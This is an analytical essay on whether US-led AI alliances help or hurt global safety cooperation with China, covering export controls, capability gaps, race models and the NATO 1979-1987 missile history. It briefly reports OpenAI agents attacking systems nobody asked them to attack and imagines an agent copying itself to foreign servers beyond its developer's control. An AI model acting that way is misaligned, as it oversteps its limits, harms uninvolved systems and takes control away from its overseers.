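# Risks that bloc-based AI alliances pose to global safety cooperation

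## AI blocs, shared dangers and the two opposed claims

An AI bloc is a group of states that share artificial intelligence (AI) technology, chips or rules among themselves and restrict outsiders' access to them. Companies, think tanks and governments have proposed such groups for years, and in December 2025 the United States began to build one, Pax Silica, around the AI supply chain. The best-known proposal is for a coalition founded by liberal democracies, with China as the main outsider. People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree over whether this would help. Critics think a bloc would spoil the chances of working with China on dangers that neither side can contain alone. Defenders think China will accept limits on AI only if it faces a coalition it cannot outlast, and that the same coalition could then enforce those limits.

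### What a bloc can share or withhold

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train these models by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, and "compute" means the chips and the computing time together. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 chips in 2023, and the number could reach millions by 2030.

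Most AI compute is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for China, just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but it covers only what Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that they rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute.

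Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking machines or models to named countries or firms. The newest American control took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting time on American chips in other countries' data centres, which let them use the chips without bringing them into China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issues the controls, said the new rule was meant to stop this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is headquartered in the US. A control aimed at China therefore also restricts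 chip sales to five other countries, which matters for the argument about non-aligned states below.

Customs officers can stop shipments of chips, but anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it. Chip controls can slow the training of such a model but cannot undo its release. Users also give up little capability by choosing one. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

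### Where the United States and China stand

In December 2026, American companies have the most advanced AI models, and Chinese companies are some months behind, though the size of the gap depends on the test. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Similar gaps appear in tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a safety institute, meaning a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. In April, CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as one that OpenAI had released the previous December.

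Other measures show almost no gap. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited Stanford University's AI Index, which put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in a ranking of front-end coding. Part of the disagreement probably comes from tests that are too easy to separate strong models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 92.9 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, the scores were 41.7 and 80.1. A gap of months therefore seems more accurate than parity. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but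 its estimate roughly agrees with that of Epoch AI, which is not part of that government.

The gap may now be growing. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted a China scholar who called it "narrow and fragile". By late November, there were reports of delays. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed insiders who said that Z.ai was behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its computing power overseas. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said the lag could reach nine months,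 which would still be within the range of the past three years.

### Three dangers that cross borders

Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass harm from AI. Three of the risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* matter most to the dispute over blocs, because no government can protect its country from them through domestic measures alone.

One shared danger is biological misuse. When CAISI put sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2, the model answered far more of them than American models did, and in more detail, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Refusals are a weak barrier in any open-weight model, since users who run it on their own machines can remove them. A user in a third country can remove safeguards set by a company in Beijing, and a pathogen made with the model's help could infect people inside and outside any bloc. How likely this is remains unclear.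 *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert warning that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) says several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. But making a biological weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) notes that experts are uncertain how much AI raises the real-world risk.

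Cyberattack capability has been demonstrated more directly. In July 2026 the British and American safety institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a 32-step job that would take a human expert around 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result applies to small, weakly defended organisations and is weak evidence about well-guarded ones such as banks. Moonshot had scheduled the model for open-weight release within days of the test. An attacker can run a downloaded model in one country against a target in another, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends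 Solutions* notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace.

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to stop it. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, might copy itself from a data centre in California to rented servers in Malaysia and China. Its developer could switch off the machines in California, but American officials would need foreign governments and hosting companies to believe them and act on the other servers, perhaps within hours. The lists of AI "red lines" collected in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* already include unauthorised self-replication.

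These criticisms don't settle the argument, because defenders of blocs can reply that if fewer developers have the compute to build a dangerous model, fewer governments need to cooperate to control it. That reply is weaker for models that are already public.

### The security dilemma

Suppose two states, Northland and Southland, each want only to be safe. Northland's leaders fear that Southland might one day use AI to break into their power grid, so they buy chips for a defensive programme and persuade their allies to sell none to Southland. Southland's leaders can see the new data centres but not what they are for, and a model that helps Northland find and repair weaknesses in its own software can also help it find and attack weaknesses in Southland's. They therefore plan for the worst, building data centres of their own and looking for suppliers outside Northland's alliance. Northland's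 leaders take this as proof that they were right to worry and tighten the ban. Both states have now spent a great deal and are in more danger than when they started, although every step was defensive.

This is a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another feel less safe and respond in kind. AI seems prone to it because so much of the technology has both civilian and military uses. Mistaken estimates of a rival's strength make it worse. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, recall the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on Soviet advantages that turned out to be fictional.

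But the story works only if Southland wants nothing more than safety. If its leaders intend to dominate Northland, they would have built the data centres anyway, and restraint by Northland would have given them a head start. Much of the quarrel over AI blocs is about which description fits China, and which one Chinese leaders believe fits the United States. Outsiders can't observe intentions directly, but they can observe how states behaved before and after a bloc formed, and the claims on each side need that kind of evidence.

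### What critics claim

A review by He and Heeks covers 62 academic publications on the "AI cold war", along with policy documents. Critics in these sources argue that the framing feeds a self-reinforcing militarisation that undermines joint research and regulation. The review is about this framing, so it shows what critics believe but not whether actual blocs have these effects. Applied to blocs, the critics' case consists of three claims.

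Critics of AI blocs say that they harden rivalry. Evidence for this would be a hostile step by a rival after a bloc formed, such as a retaliatory ban or a larger weapons programme, with records or statements linking the step to the bloc. Timing alone is weak evidence because states tend to form blocs when relations are already bad. A build-up that began before the bloc would count against the claim, as would concessions by a rival in response to a tighter bloc. The conclusion can also depend on the period examined, since a bloc could sour relations for several years and then obtain a treaty. Chinese officials denounce American chip controls as a "cold war mentality" and promise to retaliate, but their actions deserve more weight than these statements, which they would have reason to make whatever they planned.

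Critics also expect blocs to push China and non-aligned states (those firmly in neither the US-led nor the China-led group) toward rival institutions and technology. The clearest evidence would be a state that asked for entry or supplies, was refused, and then joined a competing body or switched suppliers. A state that stays in both camps' institutions is evidence against the claim. Purchases are harder to interpret. Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less at its release than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so a ministry in Jakarta that adopts it may just be saving money.

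*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) offers some evidence that international institutions are not splitting into blocs. Turbov and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. They expected the bodies to divide along geopolitical lines but found them converging on similar priorities. This evidence is weaker than it first appears. None of the bodies he names is led by China. Priorities such as data protection and workforce adaptation are only distantly related to catastrophic risk, and governments that agree AI should be accountable may still refuse to share test results with each other.

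The claim that bears most directly on safety is that blocs prevent joint work on shared dangers. A membership rule or an export control might bar the exchange of people, models or data, and distrust might prevent the exchange even where it is legal. A case cited in support of the claim should include a specific project that ended, shrank or never started for one of these reasons. Serious joint work between rivals while their blocs were at their most hostile would be strong evidence against it. Such work must involve more than a signed declaration, which requires very little of a government. Sharing the results of tests for dangerous capabilities would qualify. If the work only moved to a neutral host, the bloc closed one channel but did not end the cooperation.

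### What defenders claim

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that democracies pool research, coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment and set common norms, mainly to compete with authoritarian states. This older case for an alliance did not depend on a deal with China. Current defenders, most prominently Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, add two claims about agreements.

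The argument about leverage is that a rival will prefer an agreement only if it expects to do badly without one. Diplomats call this negotiating from strength. Suppliers must act together to create that expectation, because a rival refused by one can otherwise buy from another. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so China could not soon replace what a united group of suppliers withheld. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot show that restrictions do harm, but China could endure that harm and build its own industry instead of bargaining.

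Good evidence for leverage would be a case in which a rival refused terms while a coalition wavered but accepted them once the coalition held together, with some record of why the rival changed its position. If the rival agreed only after the pressure eased, or without facing a bloc at all, that would be evidence against leverage. The coalition must also still want a deal. If it expects to win outright, it has little reason to accept limits on its own models, so the strength that makes a rival negotiate could also make the coalition less willing to compromise. Cases in which the stronger side accepted real limits on itself should therefore count for a lot.

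Defenders also claim that cohesion makes an agreement enforceable. States that jointly control the supply of chips could track where the chips go, notice a violation and cut off the violator together. They would find violations through verification, the process by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply. A case supports the claim if members of a bloc caught a breach and imposed a penalty that restored compliance. It counts against the claim if members broke with the bloc to protect their trade, or if neutral inspectors did the work without them. Breaches by the bloc's own members are an even harder test, because an agreement has to bind both sides but a chip cutoff threatens only outsiders.

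Tracking the chips may also be harder than the argument assumes. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, more than a fivefold range. Anyone enforcing a limit on Chinese compute would therefore start without knowing how much China already has.

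## The plan for a coalition of democracies and its critics, 2024 to 2026

Amodei first set out the plan, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from their adversaries. Their lead would give them military superiority, and they could offer to share the benefits of AI with any country that backed them. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated, until even the worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition. Amodei likened the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The same month, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark quoted the passage at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and called the strategy a "suicide race".

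The United States was already denying advanced chips to China by then. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's policy partly to a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain irreversible dominance. AGI means AI that can do essentially any mental task at least as well as a person. Amodei's plan called for many states to make denial a joint policy and combine it with an offer.

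In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that Washington and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they stopped chip smuggling, closed off foreign data centres and prevented distillation. The average lead on Epoch AI's index has been seven months, so the plan requires one roughly two to three times as long. Anthropic gave two reasons why this would be good for safety. First, in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. Second, talks with China on safety have the best prospects when the American lead is large, though the paper's passage on such talks gives no example of a rival that became more cooperative as it fell further behind.

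The closest thing to evidence that a US lead makes China willing to talk came on the day Anthropic published. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials were discussing AI guardrails in Beijing, and that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was interested because the United States was ahead. Bessent had an obvious reason to favor that explanation. If he was right, it also weakens the case for a bigger lead, because the existing lead of months had been enough to start the talks.

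Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, sets out the fullest version of the coalition plan. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety testing, spread AI's economic benefits among themselves, and defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence. Each would also have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until every country had joined. It would "contain and outcompete" any regimes that stayed repressive.

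Under the coalition plan Amodei describes, China could in principle join, but the Communist Party would first have to give up methods it uses to govern. The plan does not propose a bargain in which both sides accept limits. For Beijing, the condition is closer to a demand for political change than to arms control, and it is much harder to obtain by negotiating from strength.

### Slowing down within the lead

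By September 2026 Amodei no longer wanted democracies to scale as quickly as they could. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

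According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. He feared that these projects would take the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid (roughly, the risk that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend), and that even if they avoided those risks, China would be able to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking machines from China and to stop smuggling and remote access, which the Commerce Department's November rule later restricted.

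On this view, a lead over China gives democracies time to be cautious, but the present lead of seven months is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. The 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's May paper would match it almost exactly. But if democracies use the whole lead for caution, China draws level, the close race that Anthropic warned about begins, and they have nothing left to bargain with. Export controls could prevent this by slowing China at the same time, restoring the lead as American companies use it up. The plan depends heavily on the controls working that well.

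The coalition would also have less time for safety research on each generation of AI if it gained its lead by speeding up its own development rather than by holding China back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI systems at any level of capability can help with safety research until better ones replace them. If progress runs twice as fast, each generation is available for half as long, and researchers make less headway on safety before the next one arrives.

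In Amodei's account, a lead would allow democracies to slow AI development, but pausing it would require an agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, and restated the international step as seeking coordination with China on safety while keeping the export controls. In December, Amodei said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

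*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If that is about right, the size of the lead over China matters for long delays but hardly at all for ordinary precautions such as testing models before release.

So far the US government has declined to use its lead in AI to slow development. Two days after Amodei's September essay, President Trump dismissed calls to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, as Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reported. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, likewise describes Trump as treating AI leadership as a contest with China and wanting minimal regulation. Defenders of the coalition plan could answer that a two-year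 lead would make this excuse less convincing. Perhaps it would, but a president can say that China might catch up however large the lead is.

### A model of the race

"Racing to the precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the choice between speed and safety when two teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. More safety slows a team down, so each team's score is c − s, and the team with the higher score wins.

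The remaining parameter is enmity, e, which also ranges from 0 to 1. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)* restates it, enmity describes how a team compares a rival's victory with a disaster. If a team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, it values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

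Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. If the follower lets it win, the follower can expect (1 − e)s, the value of a safe victory by the leader multiplied by the chance that it is safe. To win instead, the follower has to make up for its lower capability by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ too. Cutting safety pays if

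s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it raises its safety level until any further increase would lead the follower to undercut it. That level is s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. The follower expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from losing and just under 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from cutting corners, so it stays behind. If a bloc forms and both the lead and the enmity double, to 0.4 and 0.8, the leader's safety is still 0.5, because the follower has further to go to catch up but also more reason to try.

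| | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bloc | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Lead and enmity both double | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Only the lead doubles | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| Lead stays the same, enmity halves | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

For example, if full safety took 35 months of delay (an invented figure), today's seven-month lead would be a Δ of 0.2, and a 14-month lead, which is within Anthropic's target range, would be 0.4.

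In the model, a bigger lead makes the race safer if enmity stays the same, which supports the plan's defenders. A bloc therefore improves safety whenever it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. But halving enmity does as much good as doubling the lead, and the formula counts only the follower's enmity, which here means how badly Chinese leaders would take an American victory. The carrot in Amodei's plan could therefore affect safety. A believable promise that China would share in the benefits and remain secure lowers enmity, while a promise to contain China probably raises it.

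These results come from a very simple model. It takes the level of enmity as given, but the dispute is largely about whether a bloc increases enmity, and nobody has measured enmity. The teams in the model know exactly how far apart they are, which the estimates of smuggled chips suggest is unrealistic. They also can't negotiate or inspect each other, so the model doesn't cover leverage or enforcement.

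A careless follower could release an open-weight model that helps someone make a pathogen, however careful the leader had been, so it is also unrealistic to assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

There are also many more than two teams. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. The closest rivals of American companies are other American companies. If OpenAI is a few weeks behind Anthropic, then Anthropic's lead, Δ, is a few weeks, even if every Chinese company is two years behind. A national lead can give companies time to be cautious only if those inside the bloc agree not to race each other, which is what Amodei's proposal for coordination among democracies is meant to achieve.

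A newer model, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives a bleaker answer, in which both players race however bad the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe would hit both players whichever of them caused it, so its harm cancels out when a player compares going first with going second, leaving only the fear of coming second. The two models reach different results because they make different assumptions about timing and payoffs, so neither can predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

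### If nobody can control the AI that wins

Tegmark doubts that delay can improve safety, which both sides of the argument about a lead have so far assumed. A two-year lead would not help if learning to control AGI takes twenty years. He argues that whoever reaches AGI first will probably do so before anyone knows how to control it, and that both sides of the race would then lose, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

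Tegmark proposed that countries instead develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Each government would set safety standards, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and would forbid AGI until a company could quantify the risk and show that it was acceptably low. The United States and China would do this out of self-interest. They could then align their standards and together press other countries to adopt them, without either having to build a bloc against the other.

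Amodei answers that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and Tegmark therefore disagree mostly about a factual question, how hard AI is to control, which neither can settle yet. Amodei has moved some way toward Tegmark's position, since he now wants to slow down and cites misbehaving agents as a reason. But the two also differ in what they fear. Amodei thinks AI could make autocratic repression permanent, and someone who finds that more likely than loss of control may accept a race that Tegmark would refuse.

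One weakness of Tegmark's alternative is that self-interest restrains a government only if its leaders share his view of the danger. If Chinese leaders thought they could control AGI, American safety standards would give them a chance to get ahead, and defenders of a coalition could reasonably say that this is when it is needed. Tegmark also claimed that an entente "virtually guarantees" that China will race. Anthropic notes that China's big state programmes for chips began years before the export controls, so the controls can't have caused them. That is a fair reply about industrial policy, but a government can want its own chip industry without racing to build AGI.

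### How China might respond

In the Armstrong model, a follower that fears losing can only cut corners on safety. Bauschard raises the worse possibility that an overwhelming American lead might push Beijing to act while it still could. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Chinese leaders could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. Current Affairs similarly objects to the word "entente" because it recalls the alliances that turned a local conflict into the First World War. The comparison has some force for a coalition with a mutual-defence clause, but it is only an analogy, and FP Analytics was describing a risk, not a known Chinese plan.

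In September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony. In the same coverage, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang made a better point when he said that Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to hold China back and widen the American lead in the meantime.

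One version of negotiating from strength meets this objection. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual deal. The pressure would then serve a purpose China could accept. But the United States would have to be willing to give up part of its lead in exchange, and Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up that lead. Until the coalition says what it would trade, Beijing has little reason to see the plan as the start of a negotiation.

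### Rules that outsiders did not write

Even a coalition that kept its lead and used it carefully would govern only its own members. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026), Ryan argues that it would lack verification, because inspectors need to see the places where the dangers arise, and some of those are in countries outside the coalition. In Ryan's view it would also lack legitimacy, because states are more likely to follow rules that they helped to write. Ryan notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although their health systems and computer networks are among the most exposed.

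His model is the nuclear order, in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections included rivals as well as allies. He wants a United Nations process to design verification for frontier AI, and a body that extends beyond any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

Ryan himself provides much of the reply to his argument. Countries spent a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft and left the negotiations, so broad membership did not produce verification. The nuclear example is also less inclusive than it sounds, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any. Defenders of the coalition could say that a small group always has to go first, and Amodei does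 want the coalition to grow.

Ryan's point about verification still holds, though. A coalition can count the chips its members sell, but it can't inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou unless China agrees. His point about legitimacy is harder to judge. Governments often accept rules they didn't help write if the benefits of membership are large enough, and those benefits depend on the terms of entry, which Amodei leaves vague.

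### Who gains from the plan

Anthropic would profit from some of the policies it recommends. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue that warnings about catastrophe advertise Anthropic's skill at safety before a possible stock market listing, and that mandatory testing would burden smaller developers more than a company that already tests its models. They also read the coalition as an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added in September that Anthropic competes with China's open-source models, so a policy that weakens Chinese developers reduces its competition.

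Xiao, Yao and Guo work at Chinese universities and have their own reasons to discredit a plan aimed at China. But Karpf (2026) raises a similar suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which appeared in an American publication. Karpf writes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares.

A self-interested motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and some of the evidence is against such a motive. Amodei's testing rules would apply only above a compute threshold, which could spare most small developers. Anthropic has also turned away customers. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on its behalf, said Anthropic was the only frontier company to refuse service to majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world.

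The motive matters more where outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgement, for instance on how large a lead is enough. In May the company wrote that the gap in compute seemed to be widening, and asked for tighter export controls. In July it said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap in models through distillation, and again asked for tighter controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Both statements could be true, since one is about compute and the other about models. But Anthropic has not said what evidence would persuade it that the controls had gone far enough.

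Yao and Guo, of Fudan University, also describe an event that weakens the case for the coalition. On 12 June, one day after Amodei published his plan for democracies to share AI technology, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the company couldn't easily separate its users by nationality, it switched the models off for everyone. Yao and Guo treat this as a lesson for companies that tie themselves to a government. It is at least as much a warning to prospective members of the coalition, because the order also applied to users in allied democracies.

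## NATO's 1979 missile decision and the 1987 INF Treaty

Defenders of a coalition of democracies expect China to bargain once it faces a united group of states that it can't outlast. Western governments tried this approach with the Soviet Union. In December 1979, NATO decided to put 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe and at the same time offered talks about limiting them. Eight years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which they destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. This is the defenders' strongest historical case, though historians still disagree about how far the missiles caused the treaty.

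The idea of negotiating from strength predates these missiles. In February 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, said the country was "creating situations so strong that out of them can be grown agreement", as the New Zealand Press Association's *Counter to Possible Soviet Aggression* reported. Acheson thought an agreement with the Soviet government was useless unless it registered facts that already existed. According to a summary at the Truman Library (1950), his example was Berlin, where the Soviets had violated Western rights until the airlift made it pointless to continue. A year later the diplomat Philip Jessup, in *Negotiations with the Soviets*, reminded a colleague that their government had always said it was ready to negotiate, but had also argued that it must create positions of strength first. The phrase does not specify how much strength is enough, so an official who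 would rather not negotiate can always ask for more.

### A threat and an offer

The Soviet Union began deploying a new missile, the SS-20, in 1976. It could hit any Western European capital but not the American mainland, so the superpowers' talks on intercontinental missiles did not cover it. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) explains why this alarmed NATO. The alliance's doctrine called for a proportionate response to any attack, but NATO had no equivalent missile in Europe. If an SS-20 destroyed a West German port, an American president could answer in kind only by firing intercontinental missiles, which might bring Soviet retaliation on American cities. Europeans had reason to doubt that a president would take that risk. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, raised the problem in a speech in London in October 1977, and NATO's 1979 decision was at least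 as much about whether Europeans could rely on the United States as about the Soviet missiles.

In a communiqué of 12 December, NATO (1979) announced that it would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles. It also backed an American offer to negotiate equal and verifiable limits on both sides' missiles of this type, and promised to review how many it needed in light of the results. This combination of deployment and negotiation gave the "dual-track decision" its name. The allies did not all want the same thing from it. For British officials, arms control was "the price, not the prize", according to the historian Oliver Barton in the volume by Gassert and colleagues.

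President Reagan made the offer more specific in November 1981. Under his "zero option", the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Soviet leaders would have had to scrap missiles they already had in exchange for the cancellation of missiles not yet deployed, and they refused.

Soviet leaders also had some reason to think they could stop the deployment without conceding anything. Millions of people demonstrated against the missiles in the early 1980s, and a split over them in Schmidt's own party helped end his chancellorship in 1982. But his successor, Helmut Kohl, kept to the plan. François Mitterrand, the French Socialist president, supported Kohl in a speech to the West German parliament, although France was not taking any missiles. The first cruise missiles arrived in Britain on 14 November 1983. The West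 German parliament voted for the deployment on 22 November, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in Geneva.

The Soviet Union then stationed more of its own nuclear missiles in Eastern Europe and described them as countermeasures. Critics of blocs need this kind of evidence, since Soviet leaders themselves linked a hostile step to NATO's actions. The deployment also strained the Warsaw Pact. The Czechoslovak government accepted the new missiles only after much persuasion, and the East German leader, Erich Honecker, cautiously distanced himself from the plan.

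### The Able Archer exercise

From 2 to 11 November 1983, shortly before the missiles arrived, NATO staff practised procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Unlike earlier exercises in the series, it used new message formats and simulated a move from normal readiness to general alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then head of US military intelligence, wrote in a 1989 memorandum that a Soviet air army had responded by going on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons" (National Security Archive, 2025). In 1990 a presidential advisory board, after more than 75 interviews, concluded that some Soviet forces appeared to have been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike.

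Miles (2020) disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, arguing that the Soviet intelligence programme that supposedly caused the panic was nowhere near operational at the time and that Warsaw Pact observers followed the exercise calmly. Both accounts could be partly right, because an air army can go on alert while its political leaders expect nothing to happen. CIA analysts admitted in a heavily redacted report that they did not know how much of the wider war scare was real fear and how much Soviet agencies had created or used for their own purposes.

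The alert came before the Pershings, so they could have caused it only if the Soviets were anticipating their arrival. But according to an appendix to the same CIA report, these fast missiles gave the Soviet Union an additional incentive to launch a massive nuclear strike first if it thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. This was an especially dangerous security dilemma, because the missiles NATO deployed to deter an attack would have made one more tempting in a crisis.

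Among leaders, the events of that autumn had their clearest documented effect on Reagan. He wrote in his diary on 18 November that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that his government ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. On 16 January 1984 he gave a televised speech about the superpowers' common interests. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* recounts the political scientist Beth Fischer's argument that the speech was the turning point in his policy. Fischer has since qualified this argument and now sees Reagan as a fairly consistent opponent of nuclear weapons. Soviet negotiators did not return to Geneva until March 1985.

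### How the Soviet position changed

That month Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in three stages, beginning with the medium-range missiles in Europe and half of the superpowers' long-range weapons. At a summit in Reykjavik in October, he agreed that both sides would remove their medium-range missiles from Europe and that British and French weapons would not be counted. But he offered this only as part of a package that included limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Reagan would not accept the limits, and the summit ended without an agreement.

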